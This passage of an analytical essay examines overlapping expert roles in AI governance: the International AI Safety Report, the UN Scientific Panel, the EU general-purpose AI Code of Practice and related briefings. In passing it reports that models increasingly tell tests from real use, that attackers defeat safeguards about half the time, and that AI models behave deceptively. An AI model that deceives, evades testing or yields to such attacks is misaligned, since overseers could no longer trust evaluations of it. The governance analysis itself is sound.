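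The AI Security Institute received more than 800 grant applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, one of them from LawZero. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The advisory board has no role in selecting grants, according to a government answer in the House of Lords quoted in *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). Kahl points out that advisers could still have affected the outcome earlier by helping to set the programme's priorities. The government announced the board on the day it published the first call for proposals, so officials would have had to consult the members before then, and it is not known whether they did.

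The funded work includes mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. These fields match some of the advisers' stated interests. Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, for example, have praised research that seeks mathematical guarantees of alignment, and Marcelo Mattar has argued for insights from cognitive science. The advisers may have encouraged the institute to fund these fields, but it is just as possible that officials had already chosen them and then looked for advisers who agreed. Comparing the plans before and after the board's first advice would help to settle this.

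The UK government also cited the Safety Report in its announcement as evidence that AI capabilities were improving rapidly. Ministers could therefore draw on Bengio's assessment as well as his personal advice, and they may have wanted the fund regardless of both.

### Advisers among the UN Panel's members

The UN Panel's other members each have less power over its text than Bengio has over the Safety Report, since each is one of 40. But some hold national posts in which they could use the Panel's findings.

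Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs Japan's expert committee on AI strategy, holds the position closest to Bengio's in Canada. If the committee took up a question that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had studied, Matsuo could explain how confident the Panel's members were and where they had disagreed. He could also alert the Panel to a problem that Japanese officials were struggling with. The Panel's one-line biography of him documents the post but not the committee's advice, so it shows only that he has the opportunity to do these things.

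Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's National AI Ethics Commission and is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank. It is unclear from his biography whether the commission advises a minister, and therefore whether his seat is comparable to Matsuo's. But chairing the commission gives him a public role in Russian AI policy, which was enough to make his appointment sensitive.

When the General Assembly voted on the 40 names in February 2026, Ukraine abstained over Neznamov's inclusion. The Panel had not yet met, so Ukraine could not have been objecting to his work for it. Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, was evidently not reassured by the rule that members serve in a personal capacity. Neznamov still took his seat. By abstaining instead of voting against the list, Ukraine withheld its support without opposing the other 39.

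The case is good evidence that a member's ties can reduce acceptance of an assessment before it has published anything. It is weaker evidence about dual roles specifically, because Ukraine might have objected to any Russian with links to the state or a large Russian company, whether or not they chaired a commission. It is also unclear from the vote whether Ukrainian officials trust the Panel's findings less as a result, since they could object to one member and still find the report useful.

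The two Chinese members are harder to classify. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, has directed Zhejiang Lab since July 2023 and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The director of a major laboratory may well have officials' attention, but that is not the same as advising a minister. Song Haitao's biography credits him with linking technical innovation to "high-level policy-making" but names no government post. These descriptions are not enough to count either man as a government adviser.

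Europeans on the Panel have similar experience. Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind in Paris, was a member of the French Generative AI Commission, and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, describes himself as an experienced policy adviser. The UN was looking for people with backgrounds in AI policy as well as computer science, so it was almost certain to find some who had advised governments.

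### Government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel

Bengio came to hold dual roles because separate institutions each appointed him. Members of the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel have a dual role by design, since governments choose most of them. In its founding statement, the UK government described them as "representatives from countries attending the Summit and other partner countries". According to the UK government, the panel for the 2024 interim report included nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN.

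For example, Canada's nominee, Chief Science Advisor Mona Nemer, can comment on the drafts and then explain the final text to ministers at home. Having followed the drafting, she may also know why the writers qualified a particular claim, which an official who read only the published version would probably not know.

The arrangement can also bring national interests into the text. A nominee whose government opposes strict testing laws might criticise a finding about dangerous capabilities more harshly than a finding that suits the government's policy. Both criticisms could be scientifically sound, and the nominee might not notice examining one finding harder than the other. The report has some protection because the chair may reject comments and nominees from countries with different policies can challenge one another. The protection is weaker if most of the governments want the same thing.

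The strength of the dual role depends on whom a government nominates. Brazil's nominee, a university professor, may have no regular contact with ministers, and so may feel less pressure to defend a national position but also have fewer chances to apply the findings. A government that wants the report to inform its decisions has reason to nominate someone close to those decisions, though other countries may then find it harder to see that person as independent.

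The published rules and membership lists show who could comment and on what terms. A researcher would need the comments, the chair's responses and successive drafts to find out whether a nominee had changed the report in their government's favour. Even then, a change that favoured the government might just have corrected a mistake.

### A comparison with climate assessment

Climate scientists advised public bodies at home and helped lead international assessments at the same time before AI researchers such as Bengio did. Jim Skea held climate advisory posts in Britain while co-chairing one of the IPCC's working groups, which each prepare part of its assessment.

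Skea had less control over the result than Bengio, however. A working group co-chair shares the leadership, and delegates from other countries could have objected during the line-by-line approval of the IPCC's summary if Skea had favoured a wording because it suited British policy. Members of the Safety Report's panel can object too, but Bengio has the final decision.

The two men also differ in their relationship to the government they advised. Britain is one of many countries in the IPCC, but it commissioned the Safety Report, pays for it under the contract with Mila, and put the report's chair on the advisory board of its own research fund. Skea's career is therefore a reasonable precedent for holding national and international posts at once, but a weaker one for doing so with the final say over the text. It is a better precedent for Bengio's position at the UN Panel, where he has no guaranteed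 final say.

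## Assessment authors as chairs of regulatory drafting groups

Several contributors to the Safety Report helped draft the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI between September 2024 and July 2025. People who draft a rule have a different kind of power from advisers, whom a minister can ignore, because everyone else ends up commenting on the drafters' text.

The Code explains how companies can comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model carries "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, test the model by attacking it, protect it against intruders and report serious incidents. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic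 risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the duties vague. According to the legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators also provided for a code of practice because formal standard-setting would have taken too long to fill in the details.

### How the chairs turned comments into drafts

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, set out the chairs' job in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024). It would choose chairs and vice-chairs from academics and other independent experts, based on their expertise, independence and ability to run a large process. Applicants had to declare any interests related to the Code and could have none that might affect their impartiality. The work was unpaid, although it took time every week for months.

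The AI Office picked 13 people for four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, campaign groups, copyright holders and academics, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024.

The chairs wrote the first draft from about 430 responses to a public consultation and the results of a workshop with model developers. The Commission published it on 14 November 2024. Participants could send written comments for two weeks and speak at online meetings that the chairs moderated. The chairs and vice-chairs then worked through the comments and revised the text. They produced a second draft on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July, more than two months late.

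The AI Office wanted the final text to reflect the submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework". That left the chairs a lot of discretion. If a company wants a requirement removed and a campaign group wants it tightened, a drafter has to decide whose argument is better or find a compromise that neither side proposed.

The chairs also proposed their own drafting principles. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, wrote that measures should be stricter for more significant risks and for "uncertain risks of severe harm", and that small companies should have simpler ways to comply. They suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a company would need certain protections in place if its model showed a certain capability. They said they might still add, remove or modify any of the measures.

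*EU picks experts to steer AI compliance rules*, a Reuters report by Coulter, overstates the experts' formal power in saying they would "decide how strictly businesses will have to comply". The AI Office decided who was eligible to take part and supplied the proposal on which the chairs based their list of systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the AI Office also kept for itself the template that companies use to summarise their training data and the guidance on the scope of the rules, including which models and companies they cover.

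The AI Office also had to judge, with the AI Board of member state representatives, whether the finished Code was adequate. If the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules instead. The European Commission and the Board have since confirmed that the Code is adequate, and the AI Office chairs the taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply it. The chairs had no formal part in the adequacy decision, but they kept writing about the Code after handing it over. *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website that reproduces the Code, carries two sets of answers to common questions and an explainer that the responsible chairs and vice-chairs wrote.

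Timing may have given the chairs more leverage than these arrangements suggest. The final version of the code arrived only weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so rejecting it would have left companies without guidance when they needed it. But officials had many earlier chances to object. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists an invitation from the European Parliament in December 2024 and meetings between the chairs and a subgroup of the AI Board.

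### Who worked on both texts

Five of the 13 experts contributed to the Safety Report. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), already lists all five as contributors. It came out in May 2024, before the AI Office invited applications. Two other experts gave comments or support but were not contributors. The table covers these seven and two other vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi and Anka Reuel, who appear in neither the contributor lists nor the acknowledgements. Everyone in the table held their post on the Code from September 2024 to July 2025.

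| Person | Post on the Code | Role in the Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical risk mitigation | Chair since November 2023 |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | Lead writer, May 2024 and January 2025 editions; special adviser to the chair, February to July 2025, then consultant; writer, November 2025 update |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency | Writer, May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026 editions |
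| Marietje Schaake | Chair, internal governance | Senior adviser, May 2024 to February 2026 |
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency | Spain's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, May 2024 and January 2025 editions |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | Acknowledgements only, January 2025 edition |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, internal governance | Acknowledgements, November 2025 update; informal reviewer, February 2026 edition |
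| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | None listed |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, internal governance | None listed |

The other four experts, Alexander Peukert, Céline Castets-Renard, Matthias Samwald and Alexander Zacherl, are not on the lists either.

Some people with little or no role in the report had other ties to it, which make them part of the same network but are not dual roles. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute while advising the British technology secretary, and had earlier been a researcher at Mila, so he had worked with both organisations that staff the report's secretariat. Zacherl helped build the Institute's research team. Reuel is the first author of a paper that the November 2025 update cites, and her co-authors include Anderljung and two of the update's writers.

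The overlap was greatest in the group on technical risk mitigation, where two of the three leaders were the Safety Report's chair and its lead writer. That group worked on how to make dangerous models safer, which is also one of the report's main subjects. None of the three leaders of the risk assessment group had contributed to the report. The complaint that the same people wrote both texts therefore applies much more to some parts of the Code than to others.

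Bengio and Privitera's work on the Code also overlapped with their work on the January 2025 Safety Report. They started on the Code in October 2024. According to the UK government, the writing period for the Safety Report ended on 5 December, three weeks after the Code's first draft came out.

The Commission disclosed the connection, but not fully. Its notice introducing the experts, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, mentions the Safety Report in the biographies of Privitera and Oliver but not in those of Bengio, Bommasani and Schaake. Bengio's chairmanship of the report was public knowledge, so most participants probably knew anyway.

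Juha Heikkilä, the EU's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for the January 2025 edition, worked at the AI Office, which had appointed the Code's chairs. He could therefore comment on the assessment that some of those chairs were writing.

### From a finding to a duty

The interim edition of the Safety Report stated that all technical methods for assessing and reducing AI risks had limitations. In November 2025, after the Code was finished, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past AI models' safeguards about half the time. Recommending policy in response was outside the scope of their work as assessors.

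Suppose the same people have to draft a duty to test safeguards. EU legislators had already created this duty in the Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, where testers try to make a model misbehave. But a drafter still has to decide who does the testing, how hard the testers must try, what failure rate is acceptable and whether a company must delay a release if its model does badly. The finding that half of attacks succeed after ten attempts answers none of these questions.

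One drafter might take the assessment as a reason to require outside testers before every major release. Another might expect such tests to mostly confirm what everyone already knows, and prefer to make companies monitor how people use their models after release. A third could cite the Safety Report's finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and argue for a lighter testing duty because a pass might reassure people more than it should. Even if all three accepted every sentence of the assessment, they would still disagree about how much risk the public should bear, how much expense is reasonable and how far to trust the companies.

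The chairs took positions on such matters. Their first draft included a measure on assessments by independent experts, which partly addresses who should check a company's work.

The contrast is even clearer in how the two groups dealt with uncertainty. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They leave policymakers to weigh these dangers. In drafting the Code, Bengio, Privitera and the other chairs weighed the dangers themselves when they proposed stricter measures for severe harms whose likelihood is uncertain. This was a policy choice, though it may well be a sensible one and has some basis in an Act that requires companies to reduce systemic risks.

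This also distinguishes the job from Bengio's advisory work in Canada, where ministers and MPs made the decisions. On the Code, he and his colleagues had to decide on the wording, and a participant who disliked it had to persuade them to change it or hope that officials would intervene.

### The objection and the replies

When the same people write both the evidence and the rule, the two may no longer serve as independent checks on each other. A regulator who wants to know whether the Code's measures on technical safeguards make sense would naturally consult the Safety Report, but the report's chair and lead writer helped to draft those measures. They might also unintentionally give more space in the assessment to the problems that their rule addresses. In future editions, they may have to judge whether the Code works, and would then be assessing their own drafting.

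The November 2025 update is already a mild example. Bengio and colleagues listed the Code first among several new governance frameworks without mentioning that Bengio and Privitera had helped write it. But they also wrote that it was too early to tell whether most of these frameworks would achieve their aims. Disclosing their role would have informed readers better, but the writers did not use the assessment to promote the Code.

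There is also no evidence that anyone distorted the science to suit the rules. The interim edition came out months before the AI Office appointed the chairs, so its writers can't have tailored it to posts they did not yet have. But they may already have had views on regulation and brought them to both tasks.

Defenders of the arrangement can point first to the open consultation. Hundreds of organisations could read each draft and object to it, and the chairs did make changes, such as simplifying the copyright section in the third draft. In this respect the Code had more public scrutiny than the Safety Report, whose drafts go to chosen reviewers. But the chairs still had discretion, because they decided which comments to accept. Two weeks is also a short time for a small organisation to study a long technical document. Even if the consultation worked well, it could correct only the Code and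 not any slant in the Safety Report.

Political approval is a better safeguard because it gave the final decision to people who answer to governments. Its weakness is that officials were judging a finished text. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Commission and the Board found that the Code adequately covered the relevant duties in the Act. Several quite different codes, some stricter and some more lenient, could have passed that test, and the chairs had already chosen among them.

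Companies also do not have to sign the code. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that Meta refused to, and a company that does not sign can try to show by other means that it complies with the Act. In that sense, no scientist forced a rule on anyone. But the choice is not entirely free. The Commission says that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. A company may therefore sign a code it dislikes because the alternative is more trouble.

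The last reply is that few people know enough to do the job. A drafter who did not understand how attackers get around safeguards could easily write a test that any model would pass, and people who do understand this are likely to be in demand for assessments too. This is a good argument for some overlap, but a less convincing defence of the amount in the technical mitigation group, because the AI Office staffed the risk assessment group, whose work was also highly technical, without any of the report's contributors. The office could have kept Bengio as chair for his expertise and chosen a vice-chair other than the report's lead writer. However, it could choose only from those who applied, and it also wanted a balance of gender and geography.

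### Complaints about industry's access

Other critics thought the companies that the Code was meant to regulate had too much influence over it. In June 2025, shortly before the final version appeared, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued in Tech Policy Press that American firms were weakening it. *Regulating AI Agents* cites their complaint and concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code. It adds that the Code gives companies considerable discretion in how they comply.

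Model developers had more access to the chairs than anyone else. They could take part in the working groups like other participants, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), three weeks before there was a draft. By late March 2025 the Commission was scheduling a fourth round. It did not announce until the third draft that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build products on other firms' models.

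The AI Office justified the workshops by saying that the Code was mainly for developers, and it promised all participants the minutes. As on the ozone panels, the companies had practical knowledge but also a motive to call expensive changes impossible, and an academic chair might struggle to tell when they were exaggerating. The IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that AI stakeholders had "co-designed" the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs". She was trying to persuade companies to sign, but the critics could have quoted the same words to support their case.

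Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the January 2025 Safety Report, so companies as well as scientists could comment on both texts.

Fear of industry influence was one reason for having independent chairs. According to a commentary in Euronews (2024), many auditors thought the EU's first code on disinformation, from 2018, let companies commit to the minimum. The Commission later pressed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair, and the AI Office used that experience as a model for the AI code. If independent experts had not drafted the text, companies might have had much more control over it.

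This weakens the case for keeping assessment authors out, since a chair with Bengio's standing is harder for a large company to pressure than a lesser-known academic. But it does not address the concern about the same people writing both the evidence and the rules. The chairs could have had too much influence over which risks the Code covers and too little over how strictly companies must manage them. Still, the Commission was satisfied enough with independent chairs to use them again. *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that independent experts would lead the drafting of the Commission's next code, on labelling AI-generated content.

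## Briefings to ministers and diplomats by chairs and secretariats

An expert who briefs a minister often leaves no written record, whereas the chairs who drafted the EU's Code produced a text that anyone can compare with the Safety Report. Briefings are spoken, and the speaker chooses what to include for a particular audience. Everyone who reads a published report gets the same text, including the qualifications, but an expert with ten minutes of a minister's time has to leave out most of the findings and probably many of the qualifications.

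Lobbyists want ministers to adopt or reject a particular policy. A briefer should leave that choice to the minister, but this is hard in practice. If a minister hears that AI models can often distinguish tests from real use and asks what the expert would do about it, the expert cannot answer frankly without advocating a policy.

The briefings described here left a public record because the speakers addressed diplomats, journalists or conference guests. People probably choose their words more carefully in public than in a minister's office, so these cases may understate how far private briefings depart from the text.

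### The General Assembly briefing of June 2026

The UN Panel's formal route to governments took shape over several drafts. In the UN General Assembly's draft of June 2025, negotiators provided for one exchange a year and did not specify who would speak for the Panel. The next draft allowed up to two exchanges (United Nations, 2025), and by mid-July the UN General Assembly's negotiators had specified that delegates would question the co-chairs. The two co-chairs therefore speak for all 40 members at these meetings.

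Bengio and Ressa gave the first of these updates on 19 June 2026. They spoke for just under 20 minutes, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Four groups of states and about 30 individual countries then responded, but the United States did not speak. The Panel's report came out twelve days later, so delegates had to ask about it before they could read it. South Korea's delegate said the co-chairs had shared only the report's skeleton.

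Bengio spoke mostly about procedure. The members had split into seven working groups, and anyone could attend any group's meetings. Ressa spoke about independence and alarm. She said that when 40 people have to agree, they move toward the centre, so delegates should see the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

That remark invites diplomats to read the report as an understatement of the risks, and it may be one. But a search for consensus can also remove hopeful claims. Ressa herself said that the members' debate had ranged from risks to opportunities, with those from poorer countries pressing for the opportunities, so some members may have found the final text too gloomy. Delegates had no way to check which claims had been removed.

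The states disagreed about what they wanted from the Panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China repeated the request in its own name, and the Philippines wanted recommendations tailored to developing countries. India had endorsed the bloc's statement but urged the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid prescribing policy. Switzerland agreed that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's job.

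The EU and the UK asked how the co-chairs would, without overstepping, convey evidence that clearly pointed to a need for government action. Bengio replied that recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel's work, and that countries would bring their own values to the Global Dialogue. He restated the rule against recommendations but did not explain how the co-chairs could convey such evidence while following it. Ressa told delegates that making policy was their job, although the transcript has her adding "So we recommend" shortly afterwards, which may have been a slip of the tongue or a transcription software error.

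### Where the co-chairs went beyond the report

Both co-chairs sometimes marked a remark as personal. When asked which risks governments underrated, Bengio said he would give his opinion, then said governments had not prepared for the different directions in which the technology might develop. Ressa said "let me speak for myself" before describing an "information Armageddon". She also spoke as a victim of online attacks and asked delegates for courage. These labels help listeners tell the Panel's findings from one member's convictions, but they are easily lost when a diplomat writes a summary for the capital.

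A change of emphasis is harder to notice. Russia's delegate asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design more capable successors. Bengio said the report covered this only "very briefly", and he thought it deserved more. He then explained it at some length, saying that leading companies planned to build such systems, that AI was writing a growing share of the companies' code, and that scientists did not yet know how to control such systems. He was answering a question, and each of these statements may be accurate. But the audience heard much more about self-improvement than the report's brief coverage would suggest, and fact-checking his individual statements would not reveal that.

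He also suggested that delegates weigh how much was at stake when making decisions, as risk managers do, since strong evidence would always arrive late. He did not name a policy, but a government that follows this advice will tend to act earlier on severe but uncertain dangers than one that waits for proof.

In another answer, given before the Panel published its report, Ressa told delegates that any member could register an objection to a formulation and that this dissent "stays visible". Bengio added that members who could not support the report would have had their disagreement stated at the end, but nobody had taken this step. A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the members had presented a smoothed consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". Ressa may have meant that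 dissent stayed visible inside the Panel, but a delegate who took her literally would have expected to see where the 40 members disagreed.

The spoken account could also contain small errors. In the transcript, Ressa says that the members came from 33 countries, but the correct figure is 37. Either she or the transcription software made the mistake, and readers can catch it only because someone kept a record.

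States can also influence the Panel. The resolution describes the updates as a chance "to hear views", and the EU came with requests for thematic briefs on nine subjects, including education, labour markets and cybersecurity. Ressa replied by listing subjects that the members had already discussed, including the environment and child safety, which were also on the EU's list. The first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, was closest to the EU's request for one on cybersecurity, but the incident alone is enough to explain that choice. If later briefs follow such requests, governments with the staff to prepare long lists may have more say over the agenda than those without.

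Part of the exchange may have continued in private. Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, told delegates they could also submit questions in writing, and the EU said it would send a more detailed list.

### The launch on 1 July

The launch had a different audience because it was a press conference, where journalists asked the questions. Secretary-General Guterres opened it with what he called a single lesson from the report, that people and governments would lose influence if AI advanced without shared rules. His message to governments, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), was "Do not wait." He then left, out of respect for the Panel's independence. In a separate United Nations statement, he urged leaders to act "without delay".

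Guterres is not a member of the Panel, so the rule against prescribing policy does not bind him. But the press heard his conclusion and the co-chairs' findings at the same event, within minutes of each other. The co-chairs could keep to their mandate partly because he had already drawn the policy conclusion.

Journalists kept asking for recommendations. Al Jazeera's reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Both co-chairs declined to answer policy questions, according to a UN transcript, and Ressa argued that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

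Ressa and Bengio said more in reply to other questions. When a reporter asked what would happen if governments ignored the Panel, Ressa said, "not as a panel chair", that the press should take the facts to citizens. Asked how urgent the matter was, she listed independent assessment of AI systems, national safety institutes and incident reporting, and attributed them to the report. A journalist from Rappler, the news site that Ressa co-founded, asked what would help to fill the gaps in the evidence. Bengio noted that this was a request for a recommendation, then said the report highlighted the need for more investment in research outside the companies that build AI, and mentioned universities and other independent organisations. He leads one such organisation, LawZero, though that does not make his point wrong.

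He also returned to self-improvement. He said that some people in the companies thought it might be 18 months to two years away and that he was agnostic, but he described his role as raising a warning "that this could happen and we're not ready". "We're not ready" is a judgement about policy. It has some support in the report's central warning about safeguards, but it is blunter than that warning, and he applied it to a scenario that he had told the General Assembly the report barely covered.

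The AFP's reporter said that the IPCC had described climate science for decades and it had not worked, and asked whether the Panel's restraint was therefore a weakness. Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. He added that he and Ressa did take part in policy debates, but outside the UN process. Listeners therefore have to keep track of whether the two are speaking within that process or outside it.

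### Delhi and the European Systemic Risk Board

Bengio and his colleagues present the Safety Report wherever organisers invite them, because as its chair he has no General Assembly to report to. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the second edition came out, he discussed it on a panel at India's AI summit. The other speakers included Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister responsible for digital development and cybersecurity, and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, had both been senior advisers to the report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) includes a transcript. The session was public and included only one minister, so it is weak evidence of what Bengio tells ministers in private, though it shows what a minister may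 want from him.

Teo compared Singapore's position on AI with its position on aviation. The country builds no aircraft, but it runs a busy airport, so it has to care how others make and maintain planes. She needed findings that she could turn into workable rules, and warned that badly aimed rules could give citizens a false sense of protection. She also told the scientists that cybersecurity and harmful AI-generated images, which voters were already complaining about, would hold the attention of her colleagues in Southeast Asia. She feared those colleagues would lose interest if the discussion became too theoretical.

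This advice is useful, but a scientist who follows it will open the next briefing with images and hacking, and may not get to slower or less certain dangers. Nelson raised some of these, including anxiety about jobs and the loss of people's control over their own decisions. She argued that the threat to democracy came from many harms combined.

Nelson also went further than the report's writers are allowed to go in print. She hoped the evidence would produce "stronger political spines" and said that some form of regulation needed to happen next. Bengio, answering a question about national sovereignty, said that the world would eventually need international agreements on AI, as well as technology to verify them. Neither said whether they were speaking for the report or for themselves.

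Bengio thought there was room for a step between the evidence and the decision, in which scientists, economists and others would set out reasonable options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each. A document on pre-release testing might compare compulsory outside tests, tests by the companies themselves and monitoring after release. This step would change what a chair can say, and some of what experts now say aloud could go through review first. One difficulty, which Schattschneider identified, is that whoever draws up the list of alternatives already has power over the choice. There would also be little evidence about the consequences of rules that few countries have tried.

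The slides from an earlier talk are less closely tied to the Safety Report. In *The future of AI*, Bengio (2025) addressed the annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. The title slide listed his university, LawZero and Mila, but not his role as chair of the Safety Report. One of the 17 slides described the report as a document that "synthesizes these trends" and the associated risks. The slides before it covered rapid progress and deceptive behaviour by AI models, and those after it covered jobs, concentrated power and possible catastrophes. Audience members could easily have taken the whole sequence for the report's findings.

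The last slides could not have come from the Safety Report, which makes no recommendations. In them, Bengio called for treaties and verification technology, compared the task with past efforts to avert nuclear war, and argued that human-level AI should be "a global public good". He also mentioned LawZero's research as part of the solution. The slides differed in tone too, describing work on technical and political solutions as urgent, while the 2026 edition left governments to weigh its "evidence dilemma" for themselves.

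Bengio's forecast is a less clear case. One slide showed that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had been doubling every seven months, with the conclusion that extending the curve gave "human level within 5 years". That conclusion holds only if the trend continues. At the General Assembly nine months later, he stressed that progress might stop or continue, and that nobody could predict which. He may have told the Risk Board the same thing, but a central banker who relied on the slide alone would have seen only one scenario.

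### Why the secretariat's home matters

Staff who support a secretariat can also brief ministers and diplomats. In Delhi, Beaumont thanked his institute's staff for supporting the Safety Report's secretariat. He did not say whether they brief ministers, but they are well placed to, because they know the drafts, work for a government department, and can be called by officials without waiting for the chair. Staff who prepare a chair's slides or answer follow-up questions can also influence which findings get attention, without changing the report.

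The institute that employs the secretariat has its own interest in some of those findings. Beaumont said it tests models before and after release, tries to break their safeguards, gives grants and offers other organisations a free tool for running evaluations. He wanted many more independent evaluators, and favoured bringing researchers and policymakers together to work through policy options. If an official asks a member of the secretariat what to do about the finding that reliable testing has become harder, the answer might well be more testing by bodies like the institute. That might also be the best answer available, because few people have tested as many models as the institute's staff. An official from Brazil or China could still reasonably wonder whether a British civil servant was explaining the science or British policy.

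UN negotiators argued about which bodies should support the Panel before it existed. The first draft of the resolution, summarised in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, proposed support from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET), the ITU and UNESCO. Campaign groups objected in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* that the UN's human rights office had no defined role. Negotiators then removed the references to UN ODET, the ITU and UNESCO, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reported. The resolution the General Assembly adopted refers to capacities from across the UN system, including a multi-agency working group.

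Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, explains the resistance in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that states were unwilling to give the secretariat to UN ODET and wanted to draw on the expertise of several agencies. They envisaged administrative and logistical help, but not advice on content or working methods. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for money and mandates, and sometimes lobby governments or interpret procedural rules to suit themselves. This is one negotiator's account, but the deletions from the draft are consistent with it.

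The result looks much like the first draft, with Amandeep Gill's office, UN ODET, coordinating staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the secretariat can also draw on the rest of the UN system. Members can ask the secretariat for substantive support as well as logistics, which Oweke says is more than governments had in mind.

UN ODET describes its work on AI governance as putting coordinated approaches into practice through "science, policy and capacity-building". In July 2026 its *News and Resources* page carried the press release for the Panel's report and news of the office's partnership with African telecommunications authorities. The office had also supported the negotiations that set up the Panel, according to Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat,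 vouched for the experts' independence when he said the report had put the danger of widening inequality on the record, "independently verified".

Tucker and colleagues want "a clear firewall" between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because UN ODET has its own policy mandate. They are not hostile to the Panel. One of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and they say they have no evidence of capture.

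A single paragraph of the resolution asks the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support for both the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and does not require separate staff. This can be used to argue against Bengio's defence of the Panel's neutrality, which relies on its separation from the Dialogue. UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists Gill and the two co-chairs among the speakers at the Dialogue's opening in Geneva in July 2026.

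Moving the secretariat to another agency would not remove the problem, because the ITU and UNESCO also have AI policies to promote. Dedicated staff who answered to the co-chairs and did no work on the Dialogue would come closer to what the critics want, but they would cost money, and the resolution allows only for support "within existing resources". Publishing the notes and slides that the staff prepare for diplomats would be cheaper. The UN's assurance that it neither directs the science nor approves the findings does not cover these materials, and a secretariat could use them to favour some findings without changing the report.

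## Whether overlapping membership makes separate bodies less independent

A minister has good reason to take a warning more seriously when it comes from several expert bodies than when it comes from only one. That reason is weaker if the same people sit on several of the bodies. How much weaker depends on how many members the bodies share and how much influence those members have.

### Counting shared members

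The simplest measure of overlap is the number of names that two membership lists share. The fullest list for the 2026 Safety Report is its citation, in which Bengio and colleagues name 93 people: the chair, writers, advisers and government nominees. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 40 members, the Government of Canada lists ten on its safety advisory group, and the AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers to the Alignment Project. In *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, the European Commission names the 13 people who led the drafting of the EU's Code.

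A sixth, newer body is the Scientific Panel of 60 experts announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its members serve two-year terms, advise the AI Office on general-purpose models, and can alert it to systemic risks.

Fifteen people appear on more than one of the six lists:

| People | Safety Report | UN Panel | EU drafting chairs | EU Scientific Panel | Canadian group | UK board |
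|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
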